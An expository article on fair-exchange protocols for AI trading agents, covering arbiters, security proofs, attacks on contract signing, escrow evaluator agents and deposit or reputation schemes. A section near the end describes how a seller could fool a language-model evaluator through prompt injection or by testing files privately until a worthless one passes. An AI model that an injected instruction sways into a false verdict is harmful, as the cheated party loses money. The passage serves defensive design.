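The arbiter handles one request at a time, so its first answer settles the deal. After recording an abort, it decrypts nothing for that deal, and it accepts no abort if it has already decrypted something for either agent. If it kept no record when the buyer's agent resolved, a dishonest buyer could collect the licence, abort a second later and leave the seller unable to get its money. The arbiter also has to ignore false deposits. A dishonest seller could send a random number under the right tag, but the number would not match the public value in the buyer's request to abort, so the arbiter would cancel the deal as usual.

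Requests to the arbiter have to be private. Asokan points out that a buyer who could read the seller's request to resolve would learn the seller's secret number and could try to abort before the request arrived. A seller who could read the buyer's request would learn *r* and could use it to cancel the deal. In principle the arbiter has to keep its records forever, because a request can come at any time, but Asokan suggests it could announce a limit of several years.

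### Three runs of the licence trade

If both agents are honest and the messages arrive in reasonable time, the agents complete the six steps and the arbiter never learns that the trade took place. Each agent combines the secret number it received with the *c* it already had and gets an ordinary signature.

Suppose instead that the seller's agent goes silent after step 3. It holds the buyer's encrypted number but has given the buyer nothing that the arbiter could open. The buyer's agent waits as long as it likes and then asks the arbiter to abort. The arbiter has no record of the deal, so it marks the deal as aborted. The encrypted number is then useless, and the buyer can safely spend its 100 dollars elsewhere. If the buyer's agent had left without asking for an abort, the seller's agent could have gone to the arbiter a week later and collected the payment order. The seller's agent would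 have had to leave the licence for the buyer, but by then the buyer might have bought similar data from someone else.

In the third run, the seller's agent completes step 4 but the network delays its message. The buyer's agent gives up and asks to abort. The seller's agent has heard nothing either, so it asks to resolve at about the same time. If the request to abort arrives first, the arbiter records it and tells the seller's agent that the deal is off. When the delayed message reaches the buyer's agent, the arbiter will no longer open the ciphertext it contains. If the request to resolve arrives first, the seller's agent gets the payment order and the buyer's agent receives the licence in reply to its request to abort. Either way, both agents end up with the same outcome. A faster agent may be able to influence which request arrives first, and a later theorem shows that some such advantage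 is unavoidable.

### What the security proof covers

Asokan and colleagues define fairness through a game between an honest agent and an adversary. Suppose the buyer's agent is honest. The adversary plays the seller, controls the network and can send the arbiter any request. It chooses the texts that the two sides will sign, and it can obtain the buyer's signature on any message except the one in the exchange. It can delay the buyer's requests to the arbiter but must eventually let each one through. The adversary wins if it gets the buyer's signature on the agreed text and the buyer's agent does not get the seller's. The protocol is fair if no adversary can feasibly win, whichever side it plays. A separate condition, completeness, corresponds to effectiveness and requires that two honest agents succeed if no messages are lost and neither gives up waiting.

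The honest buyer is certain to get the licence once its agent accepts the seller's verifiable encryption in step 4, or once the seller's agent makes a valid request to resolve before any abort. The adversary can't win after that point, so it would have to obtain the buyer's signature earlier. But until then the arbiter has not opened the buyer's ciphertext, so the proof can replace the ciphertext and its spot checks with a convincing imitation that can be made without knowing the secret number. An adversary that still found the signature would have worked it out from *c* and *u* alone, and so would have broken the signature scheme.

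The proof assumes that the encryption and signatures are secure, and that the arbiter is honest and can eventually be reached. It also uses the random-oracle model, which treats a hash function as a black box that returns a random string for each new input. Real hash functions are fixed, public programs, so the proof does not rule out attacks that exploit how a particular one works.

### Why the agents need no deadline

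Earlier optimistic protocols set a deadline after which the arbiter would no longer help, but a good deadline is hard to choose. If the deadline in the licence trade were one minute, a dishonest party could block its opponent's connection to the arbiter for that minute and keep what it had taken. If it were a week, the seller might have to hold the exclusive licence all that time without knowing whether it had been sold.

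The 1998 protocol lets an agent stop waiting at any time and get a final decision from the arbiter. The agents' clocks don't have to agree, and neither agent has to tell a crash from a delay. If the buyer's agent gives up after ten seconds while the seller's reply is on its way, the principals may miss a profitable trade, but neither loses its item without receiving the other's. The impossibility results for two agents alone don't apply, because the arbiter's record determines the outcome.

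The arbiter may still take a long time to answer. Asokan and colleagues present their protocol as an improvement for goods that lose value quickly, such as stock quotes, as long as the arbiter is available. But Asokan's thesis of the same year calls the optimistic approach inappropriate for such goods, because an attacker might cut off the arbiter until the quote was worthless. An online third party would have the same weakness.

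### Which goods suit the method

To restore fairness, the arbiter must be able either to produce an agent's item without its owner's help or to cancel it. Asokan calls the first kind of item generatable and the second revocable. Verifiable encryption makes signatures generatable, and some card payments are revocable. If neither agent's item is generatable or revocable, the arbiter can only issue a signed statement that one side has done its part, which gives weak fairness.

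The ten data files are harder to generate than a signature. The seller's agent could encrypt them with a key derived from its secret number, so that completing the licence also unlocks the files. But the buyer's agent would still have to trust that the ciphertext contained the right files. Pagnia and colleagues describe four ways for an owner to make an item like this generatable:

| What the seller's agent does | What the arbiter stores | If the seller withholds the files |
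|---|---|---|
| Sends the files to the arbiter, which checks them and signs a receipt | All the files | The buyer gets the right files |
| Sends the files to the arbiter, which checks and encrypts them, signs the result and returns it with the key | The key | The buyer gets the right files |
| Encrypts the files itself and deposits the key | The key | The buyer gets the right files or proof that the seller cheated |
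| Encrypts the files, encrypts the key for the arbiter and signs both | Nothing for this deal | The buyer gets the right files or proof that the seller cheated |

The first two methods give what Pagnia and colleagues call strong generatability, which means the arbiter can always produce the item. The last two give only weak generatability, which means the arbiter may fail to produce the item but can then prove who is to blame. The fourth method has the least overhead and involves the arbiter only after a failure, but it helps the buyer less if the seller has sent junk.

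Payments can fail in a similar way. The arbiter may be able to produce the signature on an electronic coin, but the bank will reject the coin if someone has already spent it. A payment may be cancellable for only a few weeks. An airline ticket cannot be revoked once the passenger has flown, though the failed attempt to cancel it then shows that the passenger received the flight and owes the fare.

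The method works poorly for services whose quality can be disputed. If the seller's agent had offered to write a market report instead of licensing files, and then refused, the arbiter could not write the report in its place. If the buyer's agent had already read the report, the arbiter could not undo that. The arbiter would also need a way to tell a good report from a bad one. Pagnia and colleagues imagine a buyer that supplies a program to check a text for certain keywords. A seller that sees the program can pass the check by stringing the keywords together in a worthless text. The buyer could also cheat by supplying a program that sends it the text and then rejects it, so the arbiter would have to run the program in isolation.

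For a service like this, the exchange can at least preserve evidence. Asokan gives the example of a customer who buys an online travel guide that matches its description but is missing parts. The exchange was formally fair, but if the seller signed exactly what it sent, the customer can prove what arrived and take the complaint elsewhere.

### Simpler protocols

Agents don't need verifiable encryption if they can decide for themselves what counts as a signed contract. In a contract-signing protocol that Asokan also describes, the buyer's agent signs the text together with the hash of a random number. The seller's agent signs that message together with the hash of its own random number, and the two then reveal their numbers in turn. The contract is valid with either both numbers or the arbiter's signature in their place, so the arbiter can complete it without decrypting anything. If an arbiter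 issues both a cancellation and a completed contract for the same deal, its signatures prove its misconduct. But everyone who relies on the contract, including banks and courts, has to accept this special format. Shmatikov and Mitchell, in *Analysis of a Fair Exchange Protocol*, found a flaw in the contract-signing protocol of Asokan, Shoup and Waidner and showed how to repair it.

Micali's protocol for certified e-mail needs only three messages. Alice wants to send Bob a message and get a receipt for it.

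1. Alice encrypts her name, Bob's name and the message with the arbiter's public key, and sends Bob the result.
2. Bob signs the ciphertext and returns it as a receipt.
3. Alice sends Bob the message itself.

Bob can repeat the encryption to confirm that the message matches the ciphertext. If Alice doesn't send the message, he takes the ciphertext and his signature to the arbiter, which decrypts the message for him and sends Alice the receipt. The arbiter sends it in case Bob came straight there without giving her one. The names inside the ciphertext act as a simple label. If Alice sends a meaningless message, her receipt is only for that message.

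The protocol gives Alice no way to abort. After the first message, she cannot tell whether Bob has lost interest or will go to the arbiter next month. This uncertainty may not matter for a letter, but it would for an exclusive licence. Micali says the protocol can include a cut-off time, which brings back the problem of choosing a deadline.

### More than two users

The fairness game has one honest agent, one adversary and an arbiter. *Optimistic Fair Exchange in a Multi-user Setting* (Dodis, Lee and Yum, 2007) showed that a scheme can be secure for a single signer but insecure when several people use the same arbiter.

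In their example, the arbiter publishes a function that anyone can compute but only the arbiter can reverse. The buyer's agent picks a random number *n*, applies the function to get *y*, and signs the payment order together with *y*. The signature counts as complete only once *n* is known. If the buyer's agent refuses to reveal *n*, the arbiter can recover it from *y*.

A dishonest seller can exploit this with the help of an accomplice. The seller copies *y*, signs an unrelated message together with it, and gives the result to the accomplice. The accomplice claims to have done its part of a deal with the seller and asks the arbiter to complete the seller's signature. The request looks valid, so the arbiter reverses *y* and reveals *n*. The accomplice passes *n* to the seller, who now has the buyer's complete payment order without having issued the licence. Adding the signer's identity to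 the signed message does not prevent this, because the seller's signature on its own message is valid.

Dodis and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition, in which the adversary may control every other user and ask the arbiter to complete any signature those users have promised. They prove that schemes based on verifiable encryption can meet it if their components are strong enough. They also believe that earlier schemes, including the 1998 protocol, remain secure among many users, but they do not prove this for each scheme. The label in the 1998 protocol at least blocks a direct copy of the attack, because an accomplice who presents the buyer's ciphertext has to deposit the number that completes the licence, and the buyer's agent can then collect that number.

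The paper identifies another gap in the 1998 definition, which assumes that the arbiter is honest. A scheme where the arbiter kept a copy of every user's secret key could satisfy that definition, even though the arbiter could sign anything in anyone's name. The 1998 protocol gives the arbiter only a decryption key, so a dishonest arbiter could open a signature that an agent had promised but could not forge one on a contract the agent had never seen.

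## What power is left to the faster party and to the arbiter?

A fair protocol ensures that both agents get the deal or neither does, but one of them may still be able to choose whether the deal happens. Suppose the licence trade has reached step 4 of the 1998 protocol, so each agent holds the other's secret number in encrypted form. The buyer's agent should now send its number unencrypted, but it could instead pause and look for similar data at a lower price. If it finds some, it asks the arbiter to abort, and if it doesn't, it finishes the trade. The seller's agent could prevent this by asking the arbiter to resolve, but it waits to avoid the fee.

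Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that this problem exists in every protocol that is fair, optimistic and timely. A protocol is timely if either party can bring the exchange to a final outcome without the other's help. In any such protocol, a party that waits for the next message instead of calling the arbiter gives the other party an advantage at some point. A party has an advantage when it can choose between making sure that it gets the other's signature and making sure that the other never gets its signature.

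The proof looks for the moment when both options are open. Here the seller's agent is the one that waits:

1. At the start, the buyer's agent cannot get the seller's signature without the seller's help. By the end of a normal run, it has the signature.
2. Some message from the seller's agent must therefore be the first to give the buyer's agent any chance of getting the signature without further help.
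3. Just before that message, the buyer's agent must already have had a way to end the exchange alone, because the protocol is timely. It could not have ended it with the signature, so it must have been able to abort.
4. The message went to the buyer's agent and not to the arbiter. The arbiter will answer a request to abort just as it would have a moment earlier, so the buyer's agent can still abort.
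5. The seller's agent keeps waiting, so nothing closes off the abort. The buyer's agent can also carry on as normal and collect the signature. It now has both options.

The same argument works with the roles reversed, and in the licence trade the advantage changes hands:

| Latest message | Who can choose | How to cancel | How to complete | What the other agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3, buyer's number in encrypted form | Seller | Send nothing | Continue, or ask the arbiter to resolve | Ask the arbiter to abort |
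| Step 4, seller's number in encrypted form | Buyer | Ask the arbiter to abort | Continue, or ask the arbiter to resolve | Ask the arbiter to resolve |
| Step 5, buyer's number in the open | Neither | – | – | – |

Giving up timeliness doesn't help. Chadha and colleagues discuss a protocol by Boyd and Foo in which the party that starts the exchange cannot abort, much like Alice in Micali's certified e-mail. The starter is at a disadvantage even if it doesn't want to wait, because it has no arbiter to call on.

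### What a few seconds of waiting are worth

In the paper's main example, a stockbroker signs an offer to sell shares at a fixed price and a customer signs an acceptance. The customer must now keep the money ready. The customer could go to the arbiter at once but gives the broker some time to reply. The broker uses that time to look for someone who will sell her the shares at that price or less. If she finds nobody, she tells the arbiter that the customer never answered, and the arbiter cancels the deal.

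The paper gives no prices, but suppose the deal is for 100 shares at 50 dollars each, and the broker doesn't own them yet. While the customer waits, the market price is equally likely to move to 48 or 52 dollars. At 48, the broker buys the shares for 4,800 dollars, delivers them for 5,000 and makes 200. At 52 she would lose 200, so she cancels. The price was fair when both signed, but on average she makes 100 dollars and the customer loses 100, because the deal goes through only when the shares have fallen.

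In effect, the customer has given the broker a free option. If the price moves at random, the option's value grows roughly with the square root of the time the customer waits, so a three-hour wait makes it worth about 60 times as much as a three-second wait.

This matters when one agent reacts in milliseconds and the other has to ask a person. If the seller's agent needs a manager's approval before it calls the arbiter, and the manager is at lunch, the buyer's agent may have an hour to compare offers from hundreds of other suppliers. It would be safer for the manager to approve the deal before the seller's agent sends its encrypted number. The seller's agent could then call the arbiter on its own if the buyer's agent doesn't respond within a few seconds.

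The slower party can also have the advantage. If the buyer's agent has completed step 3 and is willing to wait while the seller's manager decides, the manager holds the free option. The buyer's agent can remove that option by aborting after five seconds, but it risks losing an honest trade. An agent's exposure comes from its willingness to wait, so a fast agent with patient instructions is as exposed as a slow one.

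An agent could avoid the problem by calling the arbiter as soon as it is allowed to, but then the arbiter would be involved in nearly every trade. Waiting briefly to avoid involving the arbiter is worthwhile for data files whose value hardly changes within a minute, but it may not be for currency or scarce computing time.

Shmatikov and Mitchell found that, in the simpler contract-signing protocol that uses hashes, an attacker can win a race to the arbiter by delaying a request to abort. An agent that starts an exchange should therefore treat its offer as binding once sent.

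### Hiding the advantage from outsiders

An agent with an advantage can also use it against people outside the deal. The buyer's agent could show a rival supplier that the seller has committed to 100 dollars and ask the rival for 90. Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie's *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing* calls a protocol abuse-free if no party can ever prove to an outsider that it has the power to complete or cancel the contract. Chadha and colleagues argue that a protocol can offer no more than this, because it cannot remove the advantage itself.

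Garay and colleagues achieve this with a private contract signature. In place of an ordinary signature, the seller's agent gives a proof that either the seller has signed this contract or whoever made the proof knows the buyer's secret key. This convinces the buyer's agent, which knows it didn't make the proof, but not a rival supplier, because the buyer's agent could have made it. The seller's agent or the arbiter can convert the private signature into an ordinary one, and the buyer's agent can check beforehand that the arbiter will be able to. The agents first swap private signatures and then ordinary ones.

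The 1998 protocol offers weaker protection. A rival that is online during the spot checks could choose the coin tosses for the buyer's agent and see the answers, which would convince it that the seller was taking part. The version that replaces the tosses with a hash is probably worse, because anyone can recheck its proof later.

Private signatures work only if the buyer's agent could have forged them. Garay and colleagues describe a cheat who splits its secret key with an outsider from the beginning, so that neither can use the key alone. The outsider then knows that the cheat has not forged a signature. The only defence they see is to make each user prove, in isolation, that it knows its whole key before anyone certifies the key. An AI agent whose key sits in a trusted execution environment might raise the same problem, because the hardware could prove that the agent never forged a signature.

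Abuse-freeness also conflicts with making messages attributable. If the buyer's agent keeps the seller waiting for an hour and then cancels, a private signature gives the seller no evidence to show anyone. The protection also covers only proof, so a rival seller will still cut its price if it believes the buyer's agent without proof.

### Testing the arbiter's honesty

Shmatikov and Mitchell tested the hash-based contract protocol with Murphi, a model checker that works through every state a system can reach within set limits. Their attacker controls the network but cannot break the cryptography. They found no unfair outcome in a single run with honest signers, but they found two weaknesses when they allowed a second run or a dishonest signer.

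The seller's agent can leave the two sides with inconsistent contracts. It prepares two replies to the buyer's signed message, each containing the hash of a different random number, then sends one and keeps the other secret. When the buyer's agent reveals its own number, the seller's agent combines it with the secret reply and has a valid contract. The buyer's agent hears nothing more, so it goes to the arbiter and gets a replacement contract based on the reply it saw. The two contracts have the same text but different numbers, and the protocol's rules don't specify how to enforce them.

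The other is a replay attack. Suppose a buyer orders the same data every month under an identical contract. An attacker records one exchange and later resends the buyer's messages to the seller's agent, which then has apparent proof of a new order. The buyer doesn't know about it, and the arbiter has no record because nobody contacted it.

Both attacks work because nothing ties the buyer's random number to a particular reply. In the repaired protocol, each agent signs its number together with the hash of the other agent's number. Murphi found no further attacks of this kind, but the researchers had limited the attacker to two requests to the arbiter per run. Such a search also cannot prove a protocol secure.

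A later Murphi study, *Finite-state analysis of two contract signing protocols* (2002), turned to the arbiter in the protocol of Garay and colleagues, who had said that users could hold a dishonest arbiter to account. The study found that a cheated user sometimes could not. Mitchell (2008), in *Contract-Signing Protocols*, shows how the attack works:

1. The buyer's agent sends its private signature and then asks the arbiter to abort. The arbiter records the abort.
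2. The seller's agent, tired of waiting, asks the arbiter to resolve. Its request includes its ordinary signature on the licence.
3. The arbiter correctly replies that the deal is off, but secretly passes the seller's signature to the buyer.

The buyer now has a signed licence and the seller has only a notice of cancellation. The seller cannot prove that the arbiter leaked the signature, because it looks exactly like one the seller's agent might have sent to the buyer directly. In the repair, the seller's agent gives the arbiter a private signature instead. If the arbiter converts it for the buyer, the result shows that the arbiter did so. The 1998 protocol seems open to a similar leak, since the seller's request to resolve contains its secret number. Garay and colleagues note that the protocol's users cannot prove to a judge that the arbiter misbehaved.

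Even a protocol with an accountable arbiter depends on the arbiter replying. The hash-based protocol exposes an arbiter that signs contradictory answers, but not one that stops replying, because there are then no new signed answers to compare.

### Why five arbiters can be worse than one

Splitting the job among several arbiters, to prevent any single one from cheating, fails if they don't communicate with one another and have no shared deadline. Küpçü and Lysyanskaya proved this in *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters*.

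Suppose there are five arbiters, any three of them can complete a deal, and one is secretly working for the buyer. The buyer's agent asks two honest arbiters to abort and the other two honest ones to resolve. With its accomplice, it has the three it needs and gets the licence. The seller's agent then asks all five for help, but two have already recorded an abort and the accomplice refuses, so only two will help and the seller's agent cannot complete its side of the exchange.

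Other thresholds don't help. Suppose the buyer needs *a* arbiters and the seller needs *b*. A cheating buyer with *f* accomplices among the arbiters can complete the deal with exactly *a* arbiters and have all the others abort. That leaves the seller only *a* − *f* honest arbiters, so the seller is safe only if *b* ≤ *a* − *f*. A cheating seller with *g* accomplices can do the same to the buyer, if necessary by blocking some of the buyer's abort requests, so the buyer is safe only if *a* ≤ *b* − *g*. Both conditions can hold only if *f* and *g* are zero.

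The proof assumes that an honest arbiter never switches between aborting and resolving a deal. It also covers schemes that require particular groups of arbiters, as long as an honest agent contacts all of them at once. If the agent may contact them in a chosen order, Küpçü and Lysyanskaya prove the result only for simple thresholds. They conjecture that the other ordered schemes are impossible too, partly because an attacker could bribe the arbiters at key points in the order.

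A shared deadline gets around the result, though somebody has to choose a good one. In a protocol by Avoine and Vaudenay, the seller's agent could ask any four of seven arbiters to complete the deal before the deadline, and each honest one would first pass the seller's signature to the buyer. The buyer is protected if at least one of those four is honest, and the seller is protected if at least four of the seven are. The protocol therefore tolerates three corrupt arbiters, whichever party they help, and Küpçü and Lysyanskaya proved that no protocol of the same type can do better.

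The arbiters can also exchange messages to agree on a single record. With known methods, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of arbiters, so a hundred arbiters might exchange around ten thousand messages over one dispute. A blockchain already maintains such a record, which makes a smart contract a natural arbiter for agents that use a blockchain. But the computers that run the blockchain can agree only on facts they can all check, such as which request came first, and not on whether a market report is any good.

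### Evaluator agents

Some new escrow schemes give that judgement to another AI agent. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes the Agent Commerce Protocol of Virtuals, a platform for creating and trading AI agents. Two agents negotiate and sign an agreement, then place the payment and the work in escrow. An evaluator agent decides whether the work meets the terms, and the escrow pays out or returns the money accordingly.

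*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scheme as a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain. A client puts money into a job, a provider submits work, and only the evaluator can mark the job as completed. The client gets the money back if the evaluator rejects the work or the job expires. According to Mao and colleagues, the proposal cites more than 3 million dollars of unescrowed and unverified trade between agents on the Virtuals platform, though nobody has audited the figure.

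This evaluator has more power than an optimistic arbiter because it takes part in every job that ends in payment and it judges quality, where a bad verdict may look like an honest difference of opinion. A contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion thread asked why a satisfied client couldn't release the money itself, which would be faster and more private. That change would keep the evaluator out of most jobs, as an optimistic protocol does with its arbiter.

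Another post in the *ERC-8183* thread describes a case where the provider and the evaluator are the same person using two addresses. The evaluator approves the job, the escrow pays the provider and the client gets nothing. The blockchain records an ordinary completed job, which gives a reputation system using those records no sign of harm. If the client is the evaluator instead, it could use the work and still reject it. Both sides should therefore agree on the evaluator and find out who controls it before any money moves.

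An independent evaluator may still take a bribe. The seller would gain 60 dollars more by taking the money and keeping the licence than by trading honestly, so it would come out ahead by paying any bribe below that amount. A deposit that the evaluator loses for a false verdict can discourage this, but if only one false verdict in ten is detected, the deposit has to exceed 600 dollars to outweigh a 60-dollar bribe. Somebody also has to decide which verdicts were false. In April 2026 the operator of one evaluator reported in the *ERC-8183* thread that it had staked 100 tokens on a test network and rejected a job after scoring the provider 58. The mechanism runs, but results from a test network are weak evidence of how evaluators behave when real money is at stake.

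Panels of evaluators make bribery more expensive, and a post in the *ERC-8183* thread mentions requiring reviewers to sign jointly as one option. However, Mao and colleagues warn that one attacker can create many identities to manipulate reputation systems, so three highly rated reviewers may be one person who has been rating himself. A panel is more trustworthy if each member has a verified owner and neither party can choose the members alone.

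Substitution is easier to prevent. A provider could show the evaluator a good file and send the client a worthless one, or an attacker could attach an approved payment to a different purchase. Fingerprints solve the file problem if the evaluator includes the file's fingerprint in its verdict and the client checks it on delivery. For payments, *Security and Privacy Considerations*, part of the documentation for the agent payment protocol AP2, requires each payment authorisation to refer to its own purchase.

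The evidence for these risks is uneven. Mao and colleagues consider collusion against escrow one of the more speculative of their twelve attack routes because few sources document it directly. But the published rules show that the shared-control attack is possible, and it requires no technical skill beyond opening a second account.

### A language model as the trusted third party

A language model has advantages over a human expert as an evaluator. An expert who charged 30 dollars to review the ten data files would take a third of the 90 dollars that the buyer and seller jointly gain from the trade. A model might review them for a few cents, within seconds and at any hour. It could also read material that neither side wants to show a human competitor and return only a verdict.

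Ordinary errors may be tolerable at that price. If a model wrongly released 100 dollars on two of every hundred jobs, the average loss would be 2 dollars a job, far less than the expert's fee. But this average holds only if sellers aren't trying to cause errors. A seller that learns how to fool the model can do so on every job, and if the model is publicly available, the seller can test files on it privately until a worthless one passes.

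Prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model reads, makes this worse. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent it and treat every model and agent as a potential attacker. An evaluator is especially exposed because it must read whatever the provider submits, and the provider profits from a favourable verdict. Adding more models may not help much. Mao and colleagues note that agents built on similar models can make the same mistakes, so a file that fools one member of a panel may fool all five.

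These weaknesses favour giving the model a narrow role. A program can check fingerprints and payments, so the model would only need to judge quality, on jobs small enough that a wrong verdict does little harm. Calling the model only in disputes would expose less confidential material, although the disputed cases are likely to be the hardest. For larger sums, the losing side could appeal to a person. Running the model in a trusted execution environment would let both sides confirm which model gave the verdict, and could keep the files from the evaluator's operator, but it would not protect against a file written to persuade the model.

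## When can deposits, reputation or smaller steps replace a third party?

The impossibility results assume a party that may do anything, even if it harms itself. Most buyers and sellers are less reckless. Two agents that care only about their own payoffs can complete a trade without supervision if neither can ever gain by cheating.

Tuomas Sandholm and XiaoFeng Wang studied when software agents can exchange goods safely without a third party in *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* (2002). They model an exchange as a series of states, each of which records who holds what. In each state an agent can hand something over, which leads to the next state, or exit and keep what it has. Exiting may carry a penalty, such as a forfeited deposit, a fine or a damaged reputation. The exchange is safe if completing it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by departing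 from the agreed plan while the other follows it.

Some equilibria are more reliable than others. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, continuing with the plan is each agent's best choice in every state, so the plan never relies on a threat an agent would not carry out. In a weak equilibrium, an agent gains nothing by deviating, but it may also lose nothing.

Suppose that agents can quit a swap without penalty. The agent due to make the last handover has already received everything it will get, so it will quit if it values the item it still holds. The other agent can foresee this and will refuse to make the preceding handover. Some swaps therefore cannot be safe without a third party. If the last item is worthless to its holder, that agent is indifferent between finishing and quitting, so there is at best a weak equilibrium. If quitting carries a penalty, the swap is safe in subgame-perfect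 equilibrium exactly when, at every step, the gain from quitting is no more than the penalty.

### Ten small trades in place of one

If the buyer's agent pays the full 100 dollars first, the seller gains 60 dollars by vanishing, so its exit cost has to be at least 60 dollars.

The agents could instead trade one file at a time. Each file is worth 15 dollars to the buyer and 6 to the seller, and the buyer's agent pays 10 dollars for each file just before it arrives. If they finish the trade, the buyer gains 50 dollars and the seller gains 40. The table compares these gains with what each would make if its agent quit at various points.

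| File | Seller's profit if it takes this payment and quits | Gain over finishing | Buyer's profit if it quits before this payment | Gain over finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −30 | 0 | −50 |
| 5 | 26 | −14 | 20 | −30 |
| 8 | 38 | −2 | 35 | −15 |
| 9 | 42 | +2 | 40 | −10 |
| 10 | 46 | +6 | 45 | −5 |

The seller can gain at most 6 dollars by breaking the agreement, on the last file, and the buyer never gains by breaking it. An exit cost of 6 dollars is therefore enough, a tenth of what the single payment required.

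With an exit cost of only 5, the seller would keep the tenth payment and quit without delivering the tenth file, so the buyer's agent would not make that payment. The ninth file would then be the last, and the seller would have the same reason to withhold it. This repeats for each earlier file, so the trade never starts.

The order of delivery and payment in each round also matters. If the seller's agent delivers each file before the buyer pays for it, the seller never gains by quitting, but the buyer gains 10 dollars by taking the last file and leaving. Payments can also be timed to split the incentive to quit between the two agents. If the buyer pays 97 dollars before the last file arrives and 3 dollars afterwards, each agent can gain at most 3 dollars by quitting, so each needs an exit cost of 3 dollars. Under any payment schedule, the two exit costs must add up to at least 6 dollars for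 the separate files and 60 dollars for the undivided licence.

*A Formal Model of Rational Exchange* (Buttyán, Hubaux and Čapkun, 2003) describes earlier work in which Sandholm split exchanges into smaller steps. He aimed to ensure that, at every point, both agents would be better off finishing the exchange than stopping. He called this unenforced exchange.

The saving depends on what the agents are trading. The seller gives up 60 dollars only because the licence is exclusive. If it could keep selling the same files to others, delivering a copy would cost it almost nothing, so it would have little reason to withhold one even if the buyer paid in full upfront. Splitting the trade into smaller steps would then do little to restrain the seller, though it would still help restrain a buyer who paid after delivery.

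The licence also has to be divisible. Suppose the first nine files are useless to anyone without an index in the tenth. The seller can deliver nine files, collect 100 dollars and still have something it can sell elsewhere for 60, so it again stands to gain 60 dollars by withholding the last file. It could also demand extra money for the index, since by then the buyer has paid 90 dollars for files it can't use.

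Splitting the sale into rounds also does not protect exclusivity. The seller's agent still has copies after the tenth round, and a 6-dollar exit cost would not stop it from reselling them for 60 dollars. The calculation assumes that something else, such as a court or a public register of licences, keeps each licence exclusive for its full term.

### Torn coins and locked reputations

If the last item is worthless to the agent that holds it, that agent has no reason to keep it. The torn banknote works this way, and Jakobsson's *Ripping Coins for a Fair Exchange* showed how to do the same with digital money.

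In one form of electronic cash, a coin encodes its owner's identity as the equation of a straight line. Each time the owner spends the coin, they reveal one point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the owner, but the bank can work out the line from two points and so identify anyone who spends a coin twice.

To spend a coin, the buyer's agent answers a challenge from the seller's agent with a number *s*. To rip the coin, it instead sends the remainder when *s* raised to a power *e* is divided by a large number *N*. The seller's agent can check that this half is genuine but can't deposit it without *s*. Recovering *s* from the remainder would mean taking an *e*-th root, which is infeasible without the prime factors of *N*. Once the files arrive, the buyer's agent sends *s*, and the seller can deposit the coin.

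If the buyer's agent never sends *s*, the seller can give its half to the bank, and any later attempt to spend the coin would then expose the buyer. The buyer has lost the 100 dollars either way, so it gains nothing by withholding the second half or by sending it. It could refuse out of spite, or offer to send the second half in return for a 30-dollar refund, which the seller might accept rather than lose the whole 100. Jakobsson notes that the seller cannot prove what happened and can only refuse to deal with that buyer again. If such pranks become a problem, he suggests that both sides rip coins, which would make pranks more expensive.

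Sandholm and Wang's own proposal, reputation locking, uses reputation in place of a coin. Before trading, each agent lets the other lock its reputation record. An agent can't show a locked record to new customers until the other agent unlocks it, so one that takes the files or the money and leaves loses the use of its reputation. After the trade, the agents unlock each other's records. The last to unlock already has its own record back, so it is indifferent to whether it unlocks the other's, like the buyer with half a coin.

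Either scheme would be more reliable if the last mover received a small reward for finishing. If the seller refunded one dollar after receiving the second half, the buyer would have a reason to send it, but the seller would then be the last mover and would need a reason to pay the refund.

### What a good name is worth

Reputation can create an exit cost without a locked deposit. Suppose that after each trade, the same two agents trade again on the same terms with probability *q*, and that a seller who cheats loses all this later business. Cheating then loses the seller 40*q*/(1 − *q*) dollars in expected future profit. With a single advance payment, this loss is at least as large as the 60 dollars gained by cheating if *q* is at least 60 percent. For the file-by-file trade, 13 percent is enough.

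A seller's reputation may have to cover many trades at once. A seller whose reputation is worth 500 dollars can be trusted with advance payment for eight licences, but with nine it would gain 540 dollars by vanishing. If buyers paid for one file at a time, the same reputation would cover 83 trades. An AI agent can open hundreds of trades within seconds, and each customer sees only its own, so a buyer who relies on reputation needs some limit on what the seller owes other buyers.

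Reputation also restrains an agent only if it can't easily start over under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study what happens when anyone can take a new name for free. Much cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. For instance, a new seller might have to give away its first licence, at a cost of 60 dollars, before anyone would pay it in advance. A seller that later cheated would gain 60 dollars, but under its new name it would have to give away another licence, losing 60 dollars on a trade that would otherwise have earned it 40.

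Dues-paying is hard on honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation. Their proof assumes a large population in which players meet at random, have finite lives, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes. AI agents fit the assumptions about identity and mistakes fairly well.

*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on this work, lists two remedies. One is to charge for names. A fee of more than 100 dollars would stop a seller from buying a name just to run off with one payment, but it would also keep out an honest seller that expected only two trades, with a total profit of 80. The other remedy is identifier commitments, under which each participant must keep a single name. This again requires a third party, to make sure that nobody gets a second name, though it takes no part in individual trades. Registries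 of agent reputations face the same problem, because a record of bad behaviour matters only if the agent can't discard it.

A deposit suits occasional traders better than a fee because an honest agent gets it back. With slightly more than 60 dollars at stake, the seller would prefer to deliver even if it never traded again. The deposit must back only one trade at a time, and something has to decide when to return it. If a company decides, the agents have a third party again, although in the file-by-file trade the company would hold only about 6 dollars.

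A smart contract could replace a judge by holding a deposit from each agent and returning both deposits only when both agents have signed. Each agent then has a reason to sign, because it cannot get its own deposit back otherwise. The contract does not need to check whether the files were any good. But one agent could still refuse to sign unless the other paid it 20 dollars, and the other would have to guess whether it was bluffing.

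### Rational exchange

In *Weakly Secret Bit Commitment* (1998), Syverson proposed a protocol for cases where neither agent has a deposit or a torn coin. He called it rational exchange because it leaves self-interested parties with no reason to cheat, without making cheating impossible. It has three messages:

1. The seller's agent sends a description of the item, the item in encrypted form, and the key inside a puzzle that takes a known time to solve. It signs all of this.
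2. The buyer's agent sends the payment together with a signed copy of the first message.
3. The seller's agent sends the key with a signed copy of the second message.

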